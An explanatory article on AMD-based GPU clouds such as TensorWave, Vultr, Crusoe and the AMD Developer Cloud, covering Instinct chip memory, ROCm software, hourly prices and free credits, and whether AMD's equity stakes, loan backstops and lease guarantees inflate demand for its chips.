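# AMD-based GPU clouds: TensorWave, Vultr, Crusoe and the AMD Developer Cloud

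## AMD's AI chips and the companies that rent them out

AMD-based GPU clouds are companies that buy AI chips from the American chipmaker AMD (Advanced Micro Devices), install them in data centres and rent them out over the internet. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were first designed to draw computer graphics, but AI developers now also use them to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Nvidia leads the market for these chips. AMD sells its competing data-centre chips under the name Instinct, and its customers include Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Smaller cloud companies, including TensorWave, Vultr and Crusoe, also buy Instinct chips. AMD runs its own service, the AMD Developer Cloud, for programmers who want to try the chips.

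### What a GPU cloud sells

The simplest product is a whole server, called bare metal, which usually has eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors and a network connection, and is used by only one customer. A virtual machine is part of a server that software isolates so that it behaves like a separate computer. Vultr's customers choose between the two depending on the job, according to its server supplier, Supermicro (2025). Training a large model takes more than one server, so clouds also sell clusters, in which a fast network connects many servers and a scheduling program divides the work among them. Vultr (2026) lets customers create and resize clusters themselves.

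Customers pay in two main ways. They can pay as they go, by the GPU-hour (one GPU used for one hour), or they can reserve a fixed number of chips for months or years and pay whether or not they use them. Crusoe offers Instinct chips on both terms, according to AMD's *Scalable AI Infrastructure with Renewable-Aligned Compute*.

A neocloud is a cloud company built mainly around renting out GPUs for AI, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. It finds a building with enough electricity, borrows money, buys chips and then has a few years to rent them out before newer chips push the price down. The chips often serve as security for the debt, as in a Goldman Sachs loan to Crusoe that Reuters reported in February 2026.

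An idle GPU costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one, so neoclouds and their lenders prefer long reservations to hourly rentals. Suppose a chip costs $31,000, roughly the price in a purchase that Crusoe planned in 2025. To recover that over four years, or about 35,000 hours, the owner would need to charge 88 cents an hour if the chip is always rented, and $1.77 if it is rented half the time. Interest, electricity, staff, the building and the rest of the server are extra.

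Even so, the GPU rental business spread quickly. In an interview at an AMD event, Vultr's marketing chief, Kevin Cochrane, said the rush to train AI models produced hundreds of neoclouds because customers needed GPUs and did not care where the machines were (SiliconANGLE, *Vultr bets on AMD and open stacks to win cloud AI infrastructure*, 2026).

Operators usually measure the size of a data centre by its IT capacity, the electrical power available to its computers, in megawatts. In December 2025, Vultr announced that it would put 24,000 of AMD's MI355X chips into a 50-megawatt expansion in Ohio, or about 480 chips per megawatt. That ratio is a rough guide to interpreting the much larger figures that these companies publish.

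### The Instinct chips and their memory

Four Instinct chips matter for these clouds. Of their differences, AMD and its customers talk most about memory, because a GPU works at full speed only on data in its own memory.

| Chip | Memory | Largest model whose weights fit on one chip, at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 192 GB | 96 billion parameters |
| MI325X | 256 GB | 128 billion |
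| MI355X | 288 GB | 144 billion |
| MI455X | 432 GB | 216 billion |

An AI model consists mostly of numbers set during training, called parameters or weights. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored in two bytes each, take up 140 GB of memory. Nvidia's H100, the chip AMD pitched the MI300X against, has 80 GB, so the operator must split the model across at least two chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they produce. The whole model fits on one MI300X, leaving 52 GB for the working data it stores for each conversation while it answers. This data grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Two H100s together would leave only 20 GB for it.

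AMD's advantage is a little smaller than the example suggests, because an operator can compress each weight to one byte, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The same model then takes 70 GB and barely fits on a single H100. The largest models don't fit on any single chip, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each need 2,000 GB.

The speed of a chip's memory matters as well as its size, because a model of this kind has to read all its weights from memory once for each token (a word or a piece of one) it generates. Crusoe's *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU* lists that chip's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second, so reading 140 GB takes 17.5 milliseconds, and a single conversation can run at no more than about 57 tokens a second. The MI455X reaches 23.3 terabytes per second by AMD's figures, which raises the limit to about 166 tokens a second. A chip's total output can be far higher than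 either number when it serves many users together, because they share each read of the weights.

AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 together with Helios, a rack of Instinct chips designed to work as one system. Helios closely links 72 GPUs, while earlier Instinct servers linked eight, according to Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito's report from the launch event, *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026). Every chip in the rack can reach every other in a single hop, so a very large model has about 31 terabytes of connected memory, compared with 2.3 terabytes in a server with eight MI355X chips.

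AMD's lead over Nvidia in memory capacity has shrunk. The MI300X had 2.4 times the memory of Nvidia's H100, while the MI455X has 1.5 times that of the first version of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, which Tom's Hardware put at 288 GB.

### ROCm and CUDA

The extra memory on AMD's chips helps only customers whose software runs on them. AI developers have built on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, for more than a decade. AMD's counterpart is ROCm. According to AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, it includes a compiler, drivers and libraries of ready-made routines, and it works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the frameworks in which most researchers write their models. A developer who stays inside PyTorch may have little to change, because the framework calls ROCm's routines instead of CUDA's. But engineers write some routines by hand for Nvidia's chips to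 gain speed, and a program that relies on those routines needs new versions for AMD's. AMD supplies tools that translate much of the CUDA code automatically, but the translated code may still be slow or incorrect. For instance, the MI300X runs its calculations in groups of 64 where Nvidia's chips use groups of 32, and code written for groups of 32 can slow down or give wrong answers. A customer who moves to AMD therefore has to pay engineers to test the whole program again, a cost that comes on top of the rent and doesn't appear in any cloud's price list.

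### TensorWave

TensorWave, a neocloud based in Las Vegas, is the only one of the three companies that rents out AMD chips exclusively. Its chief executive, Darrick Horton, called AMD "the only credible challenger" to Nvidia at scale, and argued that a company runs its hardware more reliably when it specializes in one family. He was speaking at an AMD event, in AMD-sponsored coverage by SiliconANGLE, *AI cloud strategy drives TensorWave's approach* (2026). His argument for specializing is reasonable up to a point. Running thousands of GPUs together is hard, and once TensorWave solves a ROCm fault for one customer, it doesn't have to solve it again for the others. But it has no Nvidia machines to offer a customer whose code fails on AMD, and it depends on one supplier for every new product.

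TensorWave began with the MI300X and raised money to install thousands of them at its main data centre. In May 2025 it announced a much bigger cluster of 8,192 MI325X chips for training models. At the time, it expected annualised revenue to exceed $100 million by the end of the year. The new cluster offers about 72 million GPU-hours a year, so the forecast works out to roughly $1.40 per available hour, or less if the older MI300X machines are included. TensorWave was evidently planning on high usage, good prices or both.

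TensorWave reported in June 2026 that all 8,192 chips in its MI325X cluster were online, and called the cluster one of the largest AMD training systems in North America. It had announced the MI355X's arrival on its platform in 2025, as one of the first clouds to offer the chip, but a year later it was still "preparing larger MI355X deployments" at several new sites.

In the same announcement, the company said it had secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data-centre capacity. This gives it a claim on sites and electricity, but the computers are still to come. At 480 chips per megawatt, the MI325X cluster needs about 17 megawatts, less than one per cent of the total. TensorWave would have to grow enormously to use the remaining capacity. It is now counting on the MI455X, the chip in the six-year OpenAI contract that Dina (2026) reported in November in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with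 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*. TensorWave's product page for the MI455X, *Built for AI Factories*, still lists the price as "TBD".

### Vultr

David Aninowsky founded Vultr in 2014 as a general cloud renting out ordinary servers and storage, so it hardly counts as a neocloud. He funded it himself for a decade. By November 2026 it had 34 data-centre regions, the newest in Chennai (Anthony, 2026, *AI infrastructure economics favor Vultr's global footprint*). Vultr started with AMD's ordinary server processors and later added its Instinct chips.

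Vultr also rents out Nvidia chips. Its customers could already rent the H100 and GH200 when it added AMD's MI300X in September 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. In July 2026 the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение described one of the largest building projects in Vultr's history, for which the company had picked Nvidia and the server maker HPE as strategic partners. Because AMD is one of several suppliers, Vultr would still have a business if demand for renting Instinct chips fell.

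Vultr's first big AMD installation came in December 2024 at Lisle, near Chicago, with several thousand MI300X chips, according to ITPro. Juniper Networks and Broadcom joined AMD and Vultr in the project to supply the networking, which matters almost as much as the GPUs in a cluster because chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Vultr then adopted AMD's next two generations quickly. Supermicro, which sells the servers, attributed part of that speed to air cooling, which let Vultr install them in existing data centres and bring them into service in weeks. Its account is promotional, but the engineering point is sound. The MI355X followed, and customers can order it through Vultr's control panel or by a software request, according to Digitalisation World's *Vultr makes AMD Instinct™ MI355X GPU available*.

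In December 2025, Vultr announced that it "will launch" a cluster of 24,000 MI355X chips in Springfield, Ohio, but gave no opening date, so these chips should be counted separately from those already running. The cluster would have about three times as many chips as TensorWave's MI325X cluster. At the price per chip in Crusoe's plan, the chips would cost about $740 million.

Helios is even further off. In July 2026 Vultr said it was among the first clouds to offer the MI455X and support for the new racks, but customers could only place advance orders, for installation between 2027 and 2028. AMD (2026) nevertheless listed Vultr and TensorWave in its August results, beside Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, among the companies by which Helios "is being deployed". By Vultr's own dates, that description includes a company that was only taking advance orders. Vultr may not be able to match the speed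 of its earlier installations, because Helios racks use liquid cooling and many existing data centres would need new pipework first.

### Crusoe

Crusoe, a Denver company, worked in oil fields before it moved into AI. Oil wells often bring up natural gas that operators can't sell profitably, so they burn it on site, which is called flaring. Crusoe placed generators and computers beside the wells and used the gas to power Bitcoin mining, in which computers earn new coins by solving mathematical puzzles that keep the currency's records secure. Oil companies avoided penalties for flaring, and Crusoe got cheap power, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Crusoe's skill at finding overlooked sources of electricity turned out to be worth more in AI. By late 2025, it had sold its Bitcoin business and was working only on AI, according to Converge Digest.

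It rents out GPUs through a service named Crusoe Cloud, but that is no longer the main event. Crusoe built the campus at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs Nvidia machines and OpenAI trained its Astra model. It also makes small data centres in its own factories and trucks them to places with spare power, as Dina (2026), in *Crusoe raises $3.9bn and starts trucking data centres to spare power*, described. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Crusoe*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, saw a company on its second change of trade, having gone from crypto mining to cloud and now from cloud to building data centres for others. (SemiAnalysis later became an investor in Crusoe, though the review is hardly a kind one.)

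Crusoe's AMD order is small compared with its total contracted capacity. In June 2025 Crusoe planned to buy about 13,000 MI355X chips for roughly $400 million, or about $31,000 a chip, and rent them out from a liquid-cooled American data centre, according to a Reuters report summarised in Evertiq's *Crusoe to buy $400M worth of AMD chips for AI data centers* (2025). At 480 chips per megawatt, they would draw about 27 megawatts. A year later Crusoe had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts across five campuses and its cloud, by the company's count in The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Touts Contracted AI Infrastructure Capacity Nears 5 GW* (2026). The AMD order is about half of one per cent of that.

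Crusoe, one of the first clouds to offer the MI300X in virtual machines, expected to open its MI355X service in the autumn of 2025 (Crusoe, 2025). Customers can now rent the MI355X, which Crusoe advertises as "available now", but the company does not say how many it offers. In February 2026, eight months after the plan became public, Reuters reported that Crusoe was still installing AMD chips in an Ohio data centre that the Canadian developer 5C had not finished building. The 13,000 figure is still only the number of chips Crusoe planned to buy.

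## The view that these clouds widen access to computing power

The case for AMD-based clouds starts with Nvidia's hold on the market. Tom's Hardware's *Dr Lisa Su broadens AMD's developer credit program* put Nvidia's share of AI hardware at 70 to 95 per cent in early 2025, enough to let it charge almost whatever it liked. Darrick Horton has described AMD as the only credible challenger. The argument is that if AMD's chips are good enough, customers who can't get Nvidia's can use them instead, and other customers have a reason to ask for a discount.

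AMD (2026) called GPU computing "one of the biggest bottlenecks in modern AI development" and said its cost is often a barrier for developers, start-ups and researchers. In a statement carried by GamesBeat, TensorWave's president, Piotr Tomasik, told customers to expect efficiency gains of up to 25 per cent and savings of 40 per cent. Vultr's *AMD Instinct™ MI355X* advertises "up to 50% lower cost". "Up to" claims are hard to test, but the clouds also publish hourly prices, which are easier to compare.

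AMD's effect on the shortage itself is less clear. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the leading chips for both AMD and Nvidia, and both companies buy memory from the same few suppliers, so making more Instinct chips may mean making somewhat fewer Nvidia ones. Customers would still gain a second seller to bargain with, even if the total number of chips hardly changed.

The sellers also promise independence from Nvidia's software. Vultr's *AMD MI355X* describes ROCm as "ensuring freedom from vendor lock-in", and TensorWave's *AMD Instinct™ MI355X* offers "zero lock-in". ROCm is open software, and a team whose program runs on both AMD and Nvidia chips can go wherever the price is better. But a team that rewrites its code by hand for AMD's chips and drops the Nvidia version still depends on one supplier. Contracts can also lock customers in. Vultr's lowest MI355X price, $2.29 per GPU per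 hour, requires a 48-month commitment, which comes to about $642,000 for one eight-GPU server.

### The AMD Developer Cloud

The argument is strongest for people who want to try AMD's chips. At about $31,000 a chip, the eight in a typical server cost nearly $250,000, not counting the rest of the machine. On the AMD Developer Cloud, a programmer can rent one chip for about $2 an hour. AMD (2025) launched the service on 12 June 2025 to "democratize access" to Instinct chips, and listed "Accelerate AMD GPU Adoption" first among its goals. The two aims don't conflict here, because AMD needs programmers to make their software work on its chips, and they can't do that without chips to test it on.

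A new user signs in with an account from GitHub, the website where programmers share code, then chooses a virtual machine with one or eight MI300X GPUs and the software it starts with. AMD (2025) explained the software options in a walkthrough later that month. Users who want full control can start with a bare operating system and install ROCm themselves, or they can choose a version with ROCm already installed. Other ready-made images add a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, a program for training large models (Megatron), or one for running finished models (vLLM or SGLang). With these images, newcomers avoid the tedious job of finding compatible versions of the drivers, ROCm and the framework.

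The user then adds an SSH key, a cryptographic key used in place of a password, and creates the machine with one click. It works much like any other rented computer. Programmers can type commands into it from their own machines or open a notebook in the browser, where they write and run code on the same page. AMD supplies worked examples, including one that builds a small AI agent to search Airbnb listings, with a model running on the rented chip.

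Other companies operate the hardware behind the AMD Developer Cloud. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company popular with small businesses and individual programmers, hosted the service at launch, and AMD now offers Vultr as a second host. AMD's terms allow it to move a user to a different host at any time.

The terms also bar users from providing a service to anyone else through the Developer Cloud, so a start-up can build a product there but has to move to an ordinary cloud before it takes on customers. Users may not seek patents on inventions derived directly from the platform either. These conditions are tolerable for a testing platform, but they seem inconsistent with AMD's description of it as "production-ready".

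In late 2026 the AMD Developer Cloud still offers only the MI300X, which AMD launched in 2023 and has followed with several newer chips. This is enough to check whether a program runs on ROCm, but developers preparing for the MI355X can't test its fast four-bit arithmetic there, because the MI300X doesn't support it.

### Free credit

AMD was slow to give small developers free time on the MI300X. Hot Aisle, a small company that rents out the chip, said it had been asking AMD and the server maker Dell for developer credits since July 2024. Nothing happened for seven months, until its founders reached AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, in February 2025. By their account, which Tom's Hardware reported, Su answered their emails over a weekend, held a staff meeting on the Sunday and told them the next day that AMD would open a wider credit scheme and could test it first with Hot Aisle. The Developer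 Cloud opened less than four months later.

AMD says an earlier scheme for its older MI210 and MI250 chips offered $100 of credit, which users could spend over 60 days at one or two dollars an hour. When the Developer Cloud launched, applicants could get 25 GPU-hours, worth about $50, to use within ten days. They could ask for more through the same form, and AMD offered further credits at workshops and hackathons. AMD has since raised the standard amount to $100 for members of its AI Developer Program and extended the deadline to 30 days.

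Members apply by giving their affiliation, intended use and a public profile, such as a GitHub page, and wait two or three working days for approval. They can instead take $50 of credit with Fireworks AI, a company that lets developers send requests to models it runs on AMD chips. That option suits people building an application, but they learn little from it about programming an AMD chip.

At $1.99 an hour per chip, the $100 credit buys about 50 hours on one chip, or a little over six hours on an eight-GPU machine. DigitalOcean's *AMD Developer Cloud GPU Pricing* set that price in June 2025, and a customer's machine still cost the same in September 2026, according to *AMD MI300X & MI355X Pricing 2026* (2026), a survey by Spheron, which rents out GPUs itself.

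Fifty hours of credit is enough for a decent trial. Spheron timed a small fine-tuning job, in which a developer adjusts an existing model for a new task, at about 34 minutes on one MI300X, so the credit would cover nearly 90 such jobs. It would cover only a small part of training a large model from scratch, which takes many chips for weeks.

The credit is also easy to waste, because DigitalOcean and AMD keep charging for a machine that is switched off. Its chip and memory stay reserved. Someone who shuts down a single-chip machine at six on Friday evening and comes back at nine on Monday morning will have used 63 hours, more than the whole credit. By then, the host will have started charging the user's payment card or, if there is no card on the account, the machine and its data will be gone. To avoid both, the user has to save a copy of the machine and then delete the original.

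In practice, the size of AMD's credit matters more than AMD's "sole discretion" over who receives it. A researcher who needs 5,000 GPU-hours would pay about $10,000 at $1.99 an hour, and the standard credit covers one per cent of that. Critics can fairly object to this discretion in a programme that promises to democratise access, but any free scheme needs some way to turn people down, and rejected applicants can still pay the hourly rate with no minimum contract.

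Universities and non-profit research groups can apply to AMD's AI & HPC Cluster programme for up to a year of free access to chips from the MI210 to the MI325X. AMD staff score the proposals every quarter, partly on the likely impact of the research, and recipients must tell the company about any resulting publications. A separate programme lets start-ups and larger businesses test the MI300X and MI325X at AMD's partner clouds before they commit to either.

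In August 2025, Keith Strier, an AMD senior vice-president, also promised Malaysian researchers and developers 100,000 free hours of GPU cloud computing (Free Malaysia Today, *AMD to provide free GPU cloud computing time to local developers*, 2025). He called it a "world-class resource" that would speed up local innovation. AMD has promised India the same number of hours.

If these are GPU-hours, each grant would run one eight-GPU server for about 17 months, or TensorWave's 8,192-chip cluster for about 12 hours. At $1.99 an hour, each grant is worth $199,000. Malaysia could give 100 research groups 1,000 hours each, enough to run a single chip for six weeks. That would be a real help to a university department with no GPUs, but it is tiny compared with what AI companies use. Even if AMD meant hours on eight-GPU servers, each grant would occupy TensorWave's cluster for only four days.

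### Hourly prices

Once the free credit runs out, price matters more. DigitalOcean offers the fairest price comparison because it rents out AMD and Nvidia chips on the same terms. The table uses DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing*, last checked on 17 November 2026, and the current price lists from Crusoe and Vultr. It pairs each AMD chip with a rough Nvidia equivalent. "Interruptible" machines, also called spot or preemptible, are cheaper because the cloud provider can take them back when it needs them.

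| Cloud and terms | AMD chip, per GPU-hour | Nvidia chip, per GPU-hour | AMD discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean, on demand | MI300X, $2.59 | H100, $4.41 | 41% |
| DigitalOcean, on demand | MI325X, $3.80 | H200, $4.47 | 15% |
| DigitalOcean, interruptible | MI355X, $4.50 | B300, $6.17 | 27% |
| Crusoe, on demand | MI300X, $3.45 | H100, $3.90 | 12% |
| Vultr, lowest advertised | MI355X, $2.29 | Blackwell, $2.89 | 21% |

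AMD's chips are cheaper in every row. At DigitalOcean, the discount is still 41 per cent on a 12-month reservation, with the MI300X at $1.91 and the H100 at $3.26, according to DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing*. The Vultr comparison is the least reliable because the AMD price depends on the 48-month contract. Spheron found a price of $2.65 for the same contract elsewhere on Vultr's website, which would cut the discount to 8 per cent.

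Prices often differ more between sellers than between chips. Spheron found the MI300X at $6.00 an hour on demand from Microsoft's Azure and from Oracle, more than DigitalOcean charges for an H100. It also found an H100 for $2.19 an hour at a smaller company, Thunder Compute, less than DigitalOcean charges for an MI300X. On Spheron's own service in September 2026, the MI300X cost more than the H100, at $3.59 an hour against $2.98. A customer who shops around for an Nvidia chip may therefore save as much as one who switches to AMD, without having to retest any software.

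A lower hourly price can also lead to a higher total cost. Spheron's fine-tuning test took 34 minutes on the MI300X and 18 minutes on an H100. The AMD chip cost about 20 per cent less per hour, but the finished job cost 51 per cent more. One small job can't show which chip is better value overall, and AMD's extra memory would matter more with a larger model. But the test shows how slow software can cancel out an hourly discount. AMD's clouds may have to offer part of that discount to persuade customers to take the risk.

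Several clouds have raised the price of the MI300X as it has aged, which suggests that a second supplier is not enough to bring prices down. DigitalOcean has raised its hourly price by 30 per cent, from $1.99 in June 2025 to $2.59 now. When it announced new prices for AMD and Nvidia chips from August 2026, it cited "strong demand for advanced GPU capacity". Hot Aisle's *Pricing* once listed the chip at $1.99 too, billed by the minute and with no contract. Spheron found that by August 2026 Hot Aisle was charging $2.99 and requiring customers to rent a whole physical server for at least a month. Crusoe has not changed its price since listing it in October 2025. Prices might have risen further without AMD, but small customers are paying more than they did a year ago.

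A listed price also doesn't help users if they can't rent the chip. When Spheron checked the cloud company Runpod in September 2026, Runpod listed the MI300X at $2.39 an hour but had none available.

For small users, the minimum purchase can matter more than the price per chip. TensorWave's *AMD Instinct™ MI300X* lists a starting price of $1.71 an hour per chip, lower than the Developer Cloud's, but the servers have eight chips, so the smallest machine costs at least $13.68 an hour. TensorWave also asks customers who want the newer MI355X to book a call first. Vultr's hourly AMD machines also have eight chips, and Vultr can interrupt them. Crusoe's smallest MI300X machine costs $27.60 an hour, or $662 a day, compared with $48 a day for one chip on the Developer Cloud.

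So the three companies with the largest AMD projects do little for someone who needs a single chip. That customer depends on AMD's own service and on smaller sellers such as DigitalOcean and Hot Aisle. In December 2026 Featherless also began running single-chip jobs on the MI325X, from $2.59 an hour, about a third less than DigitalOcean charges for the same chip.

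## The view that AMD is paying for its own demand

When TensorWave or Vultr buys Instinct chips, AMD records a sale whether or not anyone later rents them. Some of the money behind these purchases comes from AMD. It buys shares in cloud companies, promises a lender that it will rent chips nobody else wants, guarantees the rent on data centres and reserves computing capacity in other companies' clouds. If many of the purchases depend on this support, AMD's sales overstate demand for its chips, and AMD will later pay for capacity that customers don't rent.

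Investors raised this worry about Nvidia first. Babu, in *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports*, wrote that Nvidia's investments in some of its major customers had stoked Wall Street concerns about an AI bubble and "so-called circular deals". The article covers a similar deal by AMD but quotes no analyst or investor making this criticism of AMD specifically. The best evidence for this view comes from AMD's own SEC filings.

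### Shares in the cloud companies

AMD's investment arm, AMD Ventures, co-led a $333 million funding round for Vultr in December 2024, which valued Vultr at $3.5 billion. It also co-led TensorWave's $100 million round in May 2025 and its $350 million round in June 2026, which valued TensorWave at $1.55 billion. Other investors joined each round, so AMD supplied only part of the combined $783 million.

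AMD pays cash for shares in the cloud company, which spends it on chips, buildings and staff. Whatever the company spends on Instinct chips returns to AMD as revenue. AMD doesn't count the investment as an expense, because it now owns shares of the same value. If the cloud company fails, AMD loses the value of the shares but keeps the money from the chips.

A small stake can support a much larger order, because lenders want a borrower to put in some money of its own. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a loan to CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents out Nvidia chips, which covered 70 per cent of the cost of the GPUs. On those terms, $30 million of new equity would let a company borrow $70 million and order $100 million of chips. AMD kept about 53 per cent of its revenue after the cost of making its products in the quarter to 28 March, based on figures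 in its *Form 10-Q* (2026). If Instinct chips earn the same margin, AMD would make $53 million on that order before development costs, which is more than the $30 million it would lose if it had supplied all the equity and the investment became worthless. So AMD has a reason to back cloud companies that an ordinary investor would turn down.

The sums are too small to explain most of the purchases, though. At the price per chip in Crusoe's plan, the 8,192 chips in TensorWave's MI325X cluster would cost about $254 million, two and a half times the whole May 2025 funding round. AMD's stakes in private companies of all kinds were worth $1.7 billion at the end of June 2026, according to AMD (2026). Its data-centre business took in $5.8 billion in the first quarter alone.

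The shares also do not give AMD control. The investors in Vultr's round together bought less than a tenth of the company, and Vultr has since picked Nvidia as a partner for one of its largest building projects.

The valuations are weaker evidence than they look, because AMD profits from a cloud company's orders as well as from its shares, so it can pay more per share than an investor who only gets the shares. AMD can also record a gain when a new funding round raises the value of shares it already holds. It recorded $93 million of unrealised gains across all its private holdings in the first quarter of 2026. The other lead investors in these rounds had no chips to sell, which is some reassurance.

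AMD's biggest investments now go to much larger customers. After the end of June, AMD committed to invest up to $5.0 billion by the end of its 2028 financial year. It did not name the recipient in the filing, but *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a commitment of the same size to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is a customer for AMD's AI chips.

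### The loan to Crusoe

The news site The Information reported in February 2026 that Goldman Sachs was lending Crusoe $300 million to buy and install AMD chips, with the chips and related equipment as security. According to the report, AMD had offered a backstop, under which it would rent the chips back if Crusoe couldn't find customers. The terms come from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. Crusoe declined to comment, and AMD did not immediately respond to Reuters.

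The backstop let Crusoe borrow at around 6 per cent, much less than it would otherwise have paid, according to Babu. AMD borrowed at 4.2 to 4.3 per cent in March 2025. Cape Fear Advisors put CoreWeave's loans at between 7 and 15 per cent, with the lowest rate on a loan backed by a contract with Meta. Goldman seems to have based Crusoe's rate mostly on AMD's ability to pay, and only partly on Crusoe's own.

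Nobody has published the rate that Crusoe would have paid on its own. If it were 12 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year's interest on the full $300 million would be $36 million, compared with $18 million at 6 per cent. If we also assume that Crusoe repays the loan in equal monthly instalments over four years, the total interest would be $79 million at 12 per cent and $38 million at 6 per cent.

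The $41 million saving comes to about 9 cents per GPU-hour, if the loan pays for the 13,000 MI355X chips Crusoe planned to buy and they run all the time. That is small compared with the $2.29 an hour Vultr charges for the same chip on its longest contract. The backstop may matter more because it made the loan possible.

If Crusoe finds customers, it repays Goldman from what they pay, and AMD has sold up to $400 million of chips without spending anything on its promise.

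If no customer rents the chips, Crusoe still owes Goldman about $7 million a month. Without a backstop, Crusoe would have to find the money elsewhere or default. If it defaulted, Goldman could seize the chips, but it would be selling them in a market where Crusoe had just failed to rent them out. With the backstop, AMD pays Crusoe rent, which Crusoe uses to pay Goldman.

To cover the loan alone, AMD would have to pay rent of about 74 cents per GPU-hour, or $85 million a year. Over four years that comes to $338 million, most of what Crusoe paid for the chips. At its usual margin AMD would have earned about $211 million on the sale, so it would lose roughly $127 million overall, not counting electricity and the building. It could recover some of this by using the chips itself or renting them to someone else at a lower price. But AMD would have recorded the sale in the year of delivery, and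 would record the rent only over the following years.

AMD would also have to pay at a bad time, when Instinct chips were hard to rent out and new orders for them were probably falling too. AMD had $12.3 billion in cash and short-term investments in March 2026, so one loan of this size is no danger to it. Many similar promises could endanger it, because they would all fall due in the same slump.

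### Guaranteed rent

A neocloud also needs a building. A developer borrows heavily to build a data centre, and its lenders want a tenant that will still be paying rent in ten or fifteen years. TensorWave and its peers haven't existed that long. A lease guarantee solves this problem because the guarantor must pay the rent if the tenant defaults.

At the end of March 2026, AMD had a maximum exposure of $4.1 billion from guarantees on the data-centre leases of "certain" commercial partners, with terms of up to 15 years. The maximum was unchanged at the end of June. AMD does not name the partners in either filing, so the figures don't show how much of the exposure, if any, concerns TensorWave, Vultr or Crusoe.

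AMD pays nothing under a guarantee while the tenant pays its rent, and its exposure shrinks with each payment. If the tenant defaults, AMD owes the rent. The $4.1 billion is the most it could owe before any recoveries, so the final loss could be much smaller if another tenant took the building. AMD said changes in the estimated value of the guarantees were not material to its accounts, which suggests it did not expect large defaults.

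AMD sometimes gives a guarantee in exchange for warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. It can then gain from the partner's success without having invested any cash. (The warrants that AMD gave OpenAI and Meta, for which it booked a $1.1 billion charge in the third quarter according to Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, work the other way round, because those customers can acquire shares in AMD.)

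The length of these leases is a bigger concern than the total. Judging by the loans that Cape Fear Advisors listed, lenders expect loans for AI hardware to be repaid in less than five years, while a guaranteed lease can last three times as long. AMD could therefore still owe rent on a building after the chips it sold to the tenant are obsolete.

### Cloud capacity that AMD has agreed to buy

AMD has also signed multi-year agreements to buy computing capacity from cloud companies, which it expects to use in its own operations or assign to third parties. It has good reasons to do this, since its engineers need large clusters to test ROCm and the AMD Developer Cloud runs on other companies' machines.

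The same agreement can help a cloud company buy AMD's chips. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips at $31,000 each, and AMD agrees to rent a quarter of them for four years at $2 per GPU-hour. AMD records $100 million of sales at once and pays back about $57 million over the four years. The rent on a quarter of the chips comes to more than half the purchase price because it also covers electricity, the building and the cloud company's profit. Under American accounting rules, AMD can count the whole sale as revenue if it pays a fair price for the capacity, but it must subtract anything it pays above that.

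Under some of these agreements, the cloud provider may reduce the capacity, end the agreement or sell the capacity to others, and AMD then owes less. The provider can therefore count on AMD's payments when it borrows and still switch to a customer that offers more. This resembles the Crusoe backstop, except that AMD pays from the start and stops when another customer takes the capacity.

AMD does not publish a separate total for cloud capacity, but combines it with orders for silicon wafers, substrates and components, and with software and technology licences. The combined total rose from $25.7 billion in March to $30.3 billion in June. The table shows the payment schedule AMD reported for each date.

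| Payment due | Commitments at 28 March 2026 | Commitments at 27 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | $18.3 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 2027 | $2.7 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 2028 | $1.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2029 | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2030 | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2031 and later | under $0.1 billion | $0.6 billion |

Payments due after 2026 rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in three months. New cloud agreements are one plausible cause, since they run for several years. AMD may equally have ordered wafers and components further ahead because supplies were short. Not all of the $30.3 billion should be counted as support for customers, since most chip companies have large orders with their suppliers.

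After the end of June, AMD also signed data-centre leases in its own name, worth $9.5 billion, for up to 16 years, starting in 2027 and 2028. The rent is an ordinary business cost if AMD uses the space for its own engineers. But if AMD passes the space on to cloud companies, the commitment goes further than a guarantee, because AMD owes the rent whether or not anyone defaults.

### In defence of AMD's support

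The simplest defence of AMD's support is that young companies need it. Banks have little experience of renting out Instinct chips, so they charge high rates or refuse to lend. AMD knows far more about what the chips can do and could put them to use if Crusoe failed, so it makes sense for AMD to carry the risk. The danger is that Crusoe may buy more chips than it would if it carried the risk itself.

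AMD's rivals do the same, often on a larger scale. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, where OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way. Cape Fear Advisors listed a closer parallel to the Crusoe deal, a $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore that was waiting for Nvidia to settle the terms of a contract covering unsold capacity.

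*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $48.0 billion of backstops on other companies' data-centre leases at the end of September 2026, up from $16.9 billion in December 2025. The September total is nearly twelve times AMD's June figure, but AMD is a much smaller company. Relative to quarterly profit, AMD is taking a similar risk to Nvidia. AMD's lease guarantees equal about 1.8 times its second-quarter profit, while Nvidia's Ohio guarantee equals about 1.6 times Nvidia's third-quarter profit.

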